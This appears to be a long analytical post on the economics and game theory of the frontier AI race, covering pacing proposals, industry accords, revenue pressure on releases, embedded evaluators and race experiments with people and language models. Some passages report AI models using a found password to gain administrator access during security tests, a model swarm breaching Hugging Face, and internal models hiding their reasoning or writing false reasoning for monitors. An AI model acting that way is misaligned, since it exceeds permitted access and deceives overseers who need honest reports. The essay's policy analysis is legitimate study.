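If two equal states both pause, each wins half the time, which gives each an average of 0.5 if losing is worthless (W = 1). If one state races while the other pauses, and a catastrophe is no worse than losing (C = 0), racing gives it 0.85q, where q is now the racing state's chance of winning. That beats 0.5 only if q is above 0.5/0.85, or about 59 percent. If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good (C = 1), q must be above 71 percent.

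Suppose instead that losing safely is worth 0.8. If both states pause, each can expect 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If one races while the other pauses, the racing state can expect 0.85q + 0.8(1 − q), where q is its chance of winning. That is only 0.85 even if it is certain to win, so a state whose rival pauses always does better by pausing too.

The next table shows one state's average payoff, again assuming that losing is worth nothing. With the paper's setting for a fairly predictable race, a state that races while an equal rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time.

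| | C = 0 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.695 | 0.327 | −0.531 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.182 | −0.185 | −1.044 |
| Both race | 0.425 | −0.025 | −1.075 |

At C = 0, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer to pause together. At C = 3, each does best by copying the other. At C = 10, pausing is better even against a rival that races. Roussel and colleagues call these situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony, with boundaries at about C = 1.6 and C = 8.9. A fourth, Subversion, arises only when the states are unequal.

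### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Only the first column of the table is a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues cite work by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who argue that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, like the middle column. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking a promise to pause even if the other keeps it, whereas in a trust dilemma, each side wants to keep its promise as long as it is confident that the other will.

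The claim is correct for states that could live with a rival's success, as the example with a safe loss worth 0.8 shows. It is also correct for bitter enemies who think a catastrophe would be several times as bad as winning would be good. Almost anyone would presumably consider extinction that bad, but a state must also believe that racing makes it likely enough. If a state thought that racing carried a 1 percent risk instead of 15 percent and improved its odds just as much, a catastrophe would have to be about 38 times as bad as winning is good for the state to prefer pausing when its rival pauses. Two governments that agree about how bad extinction would be could therefore still be playing different games if they disagree about the risk from racing.

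Even a trust dilemma can end in a race. If a safe loss is worth 0.8 and C = 0, a state whose rival is racing gets 0.77 by racing and 0.74 by pausing. Mutual racing is therefore an equilibrium, even though each state would get 0.9 if both paused.

Tan's cancellation also appears in this model if a state that pauses against a racing rival is certain to lose. If losing is worth nothing, the state gets −0.15C from pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C from racing, so racing is better by 0.425 however large C is. Roussel and colleagues avoid this because their "pause" means full precaution, so a pausing state still sometimes wins, and does so safely.

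The timing of the decision probably matters as much as the payoffs. Tan describes the last step, when both players are ready to deploy and the first to do so wins everything. Fudenberg and Koh describe a rivalry with no last step, in which a firm that cheats always faces its rival's response. A real race could resemble Fudenberg and Koh's model early on and Tan's near the end. If the decisive capability level exists and the final stretch takes less time than rivals need to notice it, their threat to race in response can't deter cheating. Tan makes a similar point about verification, which reassures rivals while deployment is far off but can set off a sprint when one sees that the other is nearly ready. A leader can therefore slow down most safely well before the end, although the danger is hardest to prove then.

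### Asking for the ability to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and 1,386 people eventually signed it. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI research, but it did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

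The signers' comments fit the models quite well. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge that developers may need ways to coordinate. That common knowledge would do little in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side prefers to race whatever the others do, but it could be decisive in a trust dilemma, where each side would slow down if it expected the others to do the same.

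Amodei went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had sped up its own development since the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The plan had three steps:

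- Developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He considers today's models far more informative and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the threshold model, this means g was close to zero in 2023 and is now much higher. That is plausible, but nobody has measured g, and much of the case for pacing depends on its value.

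By the end of November, the proposal had become an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The speed limit would make developers wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one. According to Parekh, Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

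These voluntary steps sacrifice little progress compared with the proposed law. If a developer stood completely still while rivals advanced at METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks rivals' models can do would grow relative to its own by about 9 percent in 14 days, 30 percent in six weeks, and 77 percent in 90 days. The actual losses are probably smaller, because other work continues during the wait. Such small sacrifices give rivals little assurance, though the six-week delay is a more serious signal than the 14-day wait. If Anthropic's internal systems are only level with OpenAI's, Anthropic's waiting doesn't lower the frontier, so any benefit would have to come from OpenAI's response.

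Tan counts Amodei among the industry leaders who race because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Amodei rejects that description in his essay. He says Anthropic's "race to the top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them. Yet he also rules out a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is a saviour premium applied to rival governments instead of rival companies.

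### The White House Accord

The White House instead chose a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

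In Gan's model, audits don't slow the race if developers face no limit on speed. An audit might catch a dangerous system, but a head start is just as valuable to a developer that passes.

The Accord looks more useful under the threshold model, because audits could help firms see each other's hidden progress. Amodei says the Accord recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety procedures may not learn how far ahead its internal models are, and may be unable to tell rivals even if they do. Even perfect transparency wouldn't be enough if the companies think the hazard is below the first cutoff.

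### Objections to pacing

The AI Daily Brief lists the complaints about the July statement: regulatory capture, virtue signalling, naivety about China, and an industry asking Washington to stop work that the industry could stop itself. The last complaint has some merit. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sometimes slow down without a government, and would do so more easily if they cared about harm to others. But their result covers two firms, and there are at least three at the frontier.

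Other critics see a leader trying to protect its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when the leading company proposes it. The threshold model can be used to test that suspicion. Under the pacing strategy, a leader that slows down lets its followers catch up, whereas Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A rule that slowed everyone equally would do that, but it would need enforcement, because followers gain from progress that adds no danger. They would also have good reason to object that the rule keeps them behind the leader.

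Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. This complaint also matters for models of AI competition, in which pacing breaks down when the hazard is low, because a developer that thinks good engineering will keep the risk very small also thinks the hazard is low.

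Competition law is a more practical obstacle. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American antitrust law might prevent developers from agreeing to pause, and Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Firms that only watch and match each other, as in the threshold model, might not need an agreement, but they would then have no contract to enforce.

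The weakest part of the American proposals is their answer to the objection about China. The AI Futures Project argues that pacing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable American models to draw on. The earlier formula for gaps partly supports this. In that example, the leader advanced by 1 a month, the follower managed 0.6 on its own and copied the rest, and the gap settled at 8 months. If the leader slows to 0.8, the follower also ends up at 0.8 and the gap shrinks to 4 months. But if the leader slows below 0.6, the follower eventually overtakes it. The United States could therefore slow down somewhat on its own and still keep a smaller lead.

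Slowing down further would require China's cooperation and a way to verify it. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and to prepare verification measures. Amodei also supports talks but wants to keep the export controls on chips. Those controls slow the follower's own research, which gives the leader more room to slow down. They also give China a reason to think the United States cares more about winning the race than pacing it.

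## Revenue, release decisions and the pressure to deploy

A developer that wants to slow down still has to pay for its chips. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure, and needs money from customers or investors to do so. This need affects when a developer releases a model, how long it tests the model first, and whether it can afford to keep its best work unreleased.

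### How a release pays for research

When a developer releases a better model, customers pay to use it, and growing revenue attracts investors. The developer spends the money on computing power, and its researchers use part of that power to run more experiments and more AI systems. This helps them build a stronger model, which the developer can also release.

Anthropic's revenue grew quickly in 2026, from $4.73 billion in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), to $17 billion in the third. Money from investors can arrive even faster. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion, and that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion.

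The next step is expensive. The table combines figures from Anthropic's filings, as reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

| Anthropic in 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
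| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Computing costs | $5.6 billion | about $9.9 billion |
| Computing costs as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

The rise in computing costs used up almost four fifths of the added revenue. Anthropic blames the operating loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. Without $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares. With $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, the company isn't close to running out of money.

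The pressure comes from the $895 billion Anthropic has promised to pay later. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, although some contracts run for as long as 20 years. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that some agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand, while customers can cut usage fairly quickly. If Anthropic missed one payment, it could default on other agreements and lose access to its chips.

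Customers also notice when a developer falls behind. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slower third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Anthropic models and partly to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about another $600 million between the two quarters.

Anthropic's shareholders can't simply vote to make the company move faster. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' profits against a public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. But shareholders can still sell their stock, and a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money and pay staff in shares.

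### What a release costs

Chips used to serve customers aren't available for research. Anthropic admits it has underestimated its computing needs in the past. When that happens, it must turn customers away, take chips from its researchers or pay high prices for short-term computing capacity.

Serving more customers has also made Anthropic more dependent on its competitors. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of its computing power, while investing in it, buying its models and selling their own. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first and could learn about its plans from its orders. Between May and October, Anthropic signed deals for up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI.

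A release also exposes the model to copying, and a developer that sells only a weaker one gives its rivals less to work with.

Releasing a model can lead to incidents, since it can help criminals and more users mean more chances for something to go wrong. But keeping a model private doesn't prevent incidents. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, then changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks.

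Using models internally carries its own dangers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that misaligned behaviour by models doing its research could introduce vulnerabilities into "the training of future models". Yet company rules often focus on release. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers externally deployed models, but covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models evading oversight.

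### When to keep the best model inside

Whether revenue helps research depends on how soon it turns into chips. Suppose a unit of computing power spent on customers earns enough to buy m units D months later. Computing power is worth more to researchers early, because an early discovery speeds up everything after it, so let its value fall at a rate of ρ a month. Serving customers then helps research if

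m × e^(−ρD) > 1

If each unit used to serve customers earns two units a year later, serving them is worthwhile as long as ρ is below 5.8 percent a month. If the developer can get chips in three months, but at a higher price that reduces the return to 1.3 units, the limit rises to 8.7 percent a month. Buying expensive chips at short notice therefore suits a developer that thinks time is short. Anthropic's purchases are consistent with this, but a simpler explanation is that it underestimated demand, as it has admitted.

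When the decisive level is less than D months away, a developer can't use new revenue to buy chips in time to matter. A developer that expects to get there soon therefore has a reason to stop selling its best model and give the chips running it to researchers. This argument is weaker because investors will pay now for revenue they expect later.

Copying can be added through the earlier formula for a stable gap, G = (a − b)/c, where a is the leader's pace, b is what the follower manages alone and c is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. Suppose a release raises a by Δ, because revenue buys chips, and raises c by δ. The release widens the lead only if

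Δ/(a − b) > δ/c

Suppose the leader's pace (a) is 1, the follower's own pace (b) is 0.6 and the copying rate (c) is 0.04. A leader that withholds its best model then settles 10 months ahead. If releasing the model raises the leader's pace to 1.1 and the copying rate to 0.05, the gap is still 10 months. If internal AI doubles the leader's pace to 2, and a release still adds 0.1 to that pace and raises copying to 0.05, the gap moves towards 35 months without a release and 30 months with one. The case for withholding a model is therefore stronger the more it speeds up its developer's own research.

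Developers have options between these extremes, such as selling a weaker model or limiting who can use the best one. They then give up only the extra revenue the best model would have earned over the weaker one. That is a lot if a rival sells a model as good as the leader's best, and not much if the leader's weaker model already beats everything else on the market. Developers are therefore under more pressure to release their best model in a close race than when they have a long lead.

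### Testing time

The first signs that schedules were leaving less time for safety work came from OpenAI. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, while earlier testers had been given months. OpenAI's new safety framework relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, according to an article in The Decoder that also mentions such reports.

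Automation can make up for some of the lost time. Suppose testers find a certain dangerous behaviour once every 60 days on average. They would have a 95 percent chance of finding it in six months and an 11 percent chance in a week. If automated tests made them five times as fast, their chance in a week would rise to 44 percent. A shorter test is therefore not necessarily weaker in proportion to its length, but replacing months of testing with days would take a far larger speedup. Automation also helps least with behaviour nobody has thought to test for.

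### Promises that depend on rivals

In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on dangerous capabilities, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

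The last condition prevents a simple downward spiral. Two developers with equally strong safeguards couldn't use the clause to weaken them in response to each other, because neither may go below the other's level. But a third developer with very weak safeguards would allow both to drop to just above its level.

The exception makes more sense for misuse than for loss of control. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, a developer prevents less harm by refusing to provide the same help. But each additional system that might escape human control adds a danger of its own.

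Anthropic originally made a stronger promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Semafor reports that Anthropic dropped this pledge in favour of more flexible responses. The new version of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

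Anthropic (2026) presents the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The policy now includes a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, external review and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July 8, still includes the appendix.

The policy's main argument is that if one company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", according to PC Gamer. Gan's model only partly supports this, because in the model restraint by one of three equal developers still lowers the chance of catastrophe. A lone pause would make things worse only if the company that paused was much safer than its rivals, or if its safety research was hard to replace. Anthropic evidently believes something like this about itself, but outsiders can't easily check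 whether it's true.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a question of trust and asks how far Anthropic broke its promises. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy inside the company, thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and prefers ambitious goals. A company can adapt a goal to new evidence, but rivals can rely on it much less, which is a real loss if the race is a trust dilemma.

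### Release decisions in 2026

On April 7, six weeks after the new policy, Anthropic made its most cautious release, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. On June 9 it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

The restriction covered most of the second quarter, when Anthropic's revenue grew by 144 percent. Revenue might have grown faster with an open release, but the company didn't need to sell its strongest model to everyone to thrive. It may also have had time to wait, since Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws.

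In August, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it had changed several safety practices and was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Sixteen days later, on September 3, it released GPT-6 Astra. The new safeguards may have been good enough by then, or OpenAI may have been unwilling to wait longer.

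Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) report in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that OpenAI had also paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach. The pause is evidence that a company in a close race will sometimes stop work without an agreement. But it seems to have been brief and partial. On September 8, five days after Astra's release, OpenAI revealed that a still more powerful model had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

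By November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources cited in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). The sources said these models were far more powerful than the public ones and hard or impossible to control in internal tests. They also said the most advanced models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false version of it for their monitors. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. There was also debate inside the companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only.

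OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Staff who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues, and "many" could mean a tenth of the employees or most of them. But neither company's quoted reply disputed the account. Developers also have a worrying incentive to keep their best models internal. In one version of this option that Mills describes, companies could sell products for science or business built with their best AI, without giving customers the model itself. A developer could then keep much of its revenue, expose less to copying and use its strongest system to build the next one, while the public saw very little of this work.

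### What evaluators inside the companies can see

The main proposed remedy for this secrecy is to have outside evaluators work within the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared the evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

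OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, 2026) says that each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but that OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators can learn about an internal model before the public knows it exists, but the developer may redact the most useful parts of their reports, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. Delays also matter because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival's restraint depends on how soon it can detect a sprint.

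Critics also question the evaluators' independence. Mills (2026) reports concerns in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* about evaluators' close ties to the industry and the investors and funders they share with it. Unlike bank examiners, who work for a government that can punish the bank, evaluators invited in by a company have no power to punish it and may worry that it won't invite them again.

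### Whether caution pays

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. The experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Assuming practical precautions were in place, they put the chance at 10 percent or less. These figures are averages of personal judgements and don't measure how often races end badly.

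The companies' conduct is mixed evidence for a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety because the others do. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for withdrawing its pledge, and it admits in its prospectus that capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. But a company can weaken its promises and still do more safety work, and Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos after withdrawing the pledge. Most of the cautious decisions followed an incident or an alarming test result, which suggests that companies are more willing to slow down for a danger they have just seen than for one they have only predicted.

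Chinese developers have recently become more cautious despite being behind. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that only about 31 (3.6 percent) came with a safety report. But in autumn 2026, Tencent published an 81-page report with independent evaluations, Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its latest model, and Z.ai released a model's weights in stages. Domestic pressure may explain some of this caution, since Chinese officials have announced plans for broad AI legislation.

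Customers reward developers for some kinds of care. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on businesses, which presumably want reliable models. This doesn't show that businesses would pay more to prevent a catastrophe. Safety fears could even lead them to switch to open-weight models, which some customers consider safer as well as cheaper.

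The US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic's revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters, so the refusal was far from ruinous. However, this form of caution applied to how customers may use a model rather than to how fast the company builds the next one.

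Liability should reward caution more directly, but it works poorly for the largest disasters. Trout notes that a company can't pay out more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to care about damage beyond that. If a company worth $965 billion caused $5 trillion of harm, it could pay for less than a fifth. Anthropic's prospectus warns that even the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

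Reputation has a similar weakness. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 hurt the whole American nuclear industry, and Trout expects an AI disaster to do the same to AI companies. A careless developer would bear only part of that damage because the rest would fall on its more careful rivals.

### Which developers the loop favours

The SpaceX deals are the clearest sign that revenue from customers can help a developer overtake richer rivals. SpaceX could use the chips to train xAI's models, but it is renting them to a competitor with more customers to pay for them. If this continues, the developer with the best products will get more computing power, which could turn a small market lead into a larger research lead.

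Sales are a poor guide to which developer has the strongest internal models. Nobody could have inferred from Astra's sales that OpenAI already had a stronger model. A developer that stopped releasing its best models might appear to be falling behind while its lead was growing.

Google could keep its best model private for longer than Anthropic or OpenAI without running short of money, because it has other businesses to pay for its AI, has announced plans to raise another $80 billion, and supplies computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic would find it hard to hold back its best model while it owes minimum payments to its suppliers. If those suppliers came to believe that the decisive level was close, they would have a strong reason to keep as many chips for themselves as their contracts allowed.

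## Whether leaders or laggards take the risks in experiments

Models of the race differ on whether a developer that is behind will skip precautions to catch up. In the one-shot race with public capabilities, the leader cuts safety when a rival is close, which makes the winner more dangerous but doesn't change who wins. In other models, the developer that is behind takes the risks. A less careful developer can overtake a more careful one only in this case.

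### Why a laggard might gamble

A gamble is worth more to someone who is losing. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, Cabral and Anderson model two rivals who can change how variable their progress is, but not its average. In this model, patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead.

Suppose a follower is two steps behind and each side has one move left. A safe move gains one step. A risky move gains four steps or loses two with equal probability, so it also gains one on average. If the leader plays safe, the follower is certain to lose with a safe move but wins half the time with a risky one. A leader who made the risky move against a follower who played safe would turn a certain win into an even chance.

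A follower can also drop out. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that isn't far behind stays in the contest, hoping a risky move will let it catch up. If the outcome of that move becomes predictable, even a tiny lead makes the follower quit.

Neither model includes a disaster that hurts both sides. *Safety Not Guaranteed* does, and it finds that a laggard cuts corners if it is close to the leader and the two are bitter enemies. Otherwise it holds back unless it catches up. A simplified version shows why. Let winning be worth 0, losing −e (where e is enmity) and a disaster −1. A laggard that is sure to lose if it waits gets −e. If it deploys early, it wins with probability w, causes a disaster with probability d and otherwise still loses. Deploying early is better if

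e > d/(w + d)

With d = 0.3, a close laggard (w = 0.3) gambles if enmity is above 0.5, while a distant one (w = 0.05) gambles only if enmity is above 0.86. In theory, then, laggards can be reckless or cautious, and experiments might show which is more common.

### The evolutionary race game

The experiments derive from a game in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Players in this game tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most instead of calculating their best move, so successful strategies spread through the population.

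Two teams race to complete W rounds of development. Each round, a safe team pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a prize, B, and teams that finish together split it. Teams also share a smaller benefit in every round. A team that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time loses everything with probability p/2.

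When the prize is much larger than the benefits along the way, each team's average payoff per round, in units of B/W, is roughly:

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1/2 | 0 |
| **Unsafe** | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

But safe play may still fail to spread. In a population split evenly between the two strategies, it earns more only if 1/2 + 0 is greater than (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, or

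p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would be better off if all teams were safe. At p = 0.6, for example, two safe teams get 0.5 each and two unsafe teams get 0.3 each, but an unsafe team facing a safe rival gets 0.6.

This range grows with more teams, because it becomes more likely that an unsafe team wins. If the prize is very distant, the problem can reverse, and teams may be more careful than their own payoffs justify when the risk is low. The thresholds are based only on the teams' payoffs, so they leave out harm to everyone else.

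*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models players who compete only with their neighbours in a network. Unsafe play became much rarer when a few players had many connections and most had few, but a regular grid made almost no difference. This offers little reassurance about the frontier, where each of the three leading companies competes directly with the other two.

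The original game can't show whether leaders or laggards take the risks, because none of its strategies depends on who is ahead. Each player always plays safe, always plays unsafe, or starts safe and then copies its rival's last move.

### What people did

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a version of the game online. They recruited 471 workers through the platform Prolific, and 340 finished. Each player ran an imaginary company against one randomly chosen rival and could see both companies' progress and past moves.

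A Safe choice advanced a company by 1 step and an Unsafe one by 1.5. A round paid each player 1 unit if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

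Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six rounds out of nine faced a 40 percent risk.

The results did not support the hypotheses that the researchers registered in advance. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time whether the maximum risk was 60 or 90 percent. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. In a condition the researchers added later, with a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation.

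The findings about rivalry come from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that players copied each other. If the rival had just chosen Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it too were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. Doubling the odds raises a 50 percent chance to 67 percent. In a planned regression that gives each pair its own baseline, the ratio was only 1.3, just short of statistical significance. But that method probably hides some copying, because two players who copy each other end up alike.

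Copying a rival who keeps taking risks makes a race more dangerous without helping the copier catch up. If one player chooses Unsafe in every round and the other starts with Safe and then copies the first, the first player stays half a step ahead and wins. The copier catches up only if the first player goes back to Safe.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Adding up the coefficients of the fullest regression gives the change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step a player is ahead:

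| Choices in the last round | Change in odds per step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Players who were behind therefore took more risks only if they had just played safe. The first figure is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.11). Fernández Domingos and Han don't test the other three sums separately. Since players chose Unsafe 58 percent of the time overall, the last two rows probably cover more than half of the decisions.

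The scoring makes all of these figures hard to interpret. Both players start level and each Unsafe choice is worth an extra half step, so a player can get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than their rival, not through better ideas or more chips. Leaders are therefore more likely to be people who like to play Unsafe, which could hide a real tendency of laggards to gamble. A player who is behind also always faces a rival who has taken more risks, so an Unsafe choice might be retaliation instead of an attempt to catch up.

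Losing could also pay better than winning. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, one player always chooses Unsafe, and the other starts with Safe and then copies the first. Over nine rounds, the loser earns 16.6 units, while the winner averages only 11.8 because of the likely setback. A player who had given up on winning could choose Unsafe at no risk and earn 1.4 units more each round. Some laggards who seemed to be gambling may have chosen Unsafe for this extra money.

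### What language models did

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) put language models in the same game, with the same payoffs and the same ending rule. Over the first five rounds, the human players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time on average. Of the seven models compared with them, GPT-5-nano chose it 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The other three, all Google Gemini Flash models, ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

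The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The next table shows how often players chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The figures cover whole games for the models, but only the second round onward for people.

| | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
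| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 was the most extreme. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. That policy is sensible for two players who expect to behave alike. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe average 59 units each, while two who are always unsafe average 61 at a maximum risk of 10 percent and 7 at 90 percent. The result doesn't show whether Opus 5 worked this out.

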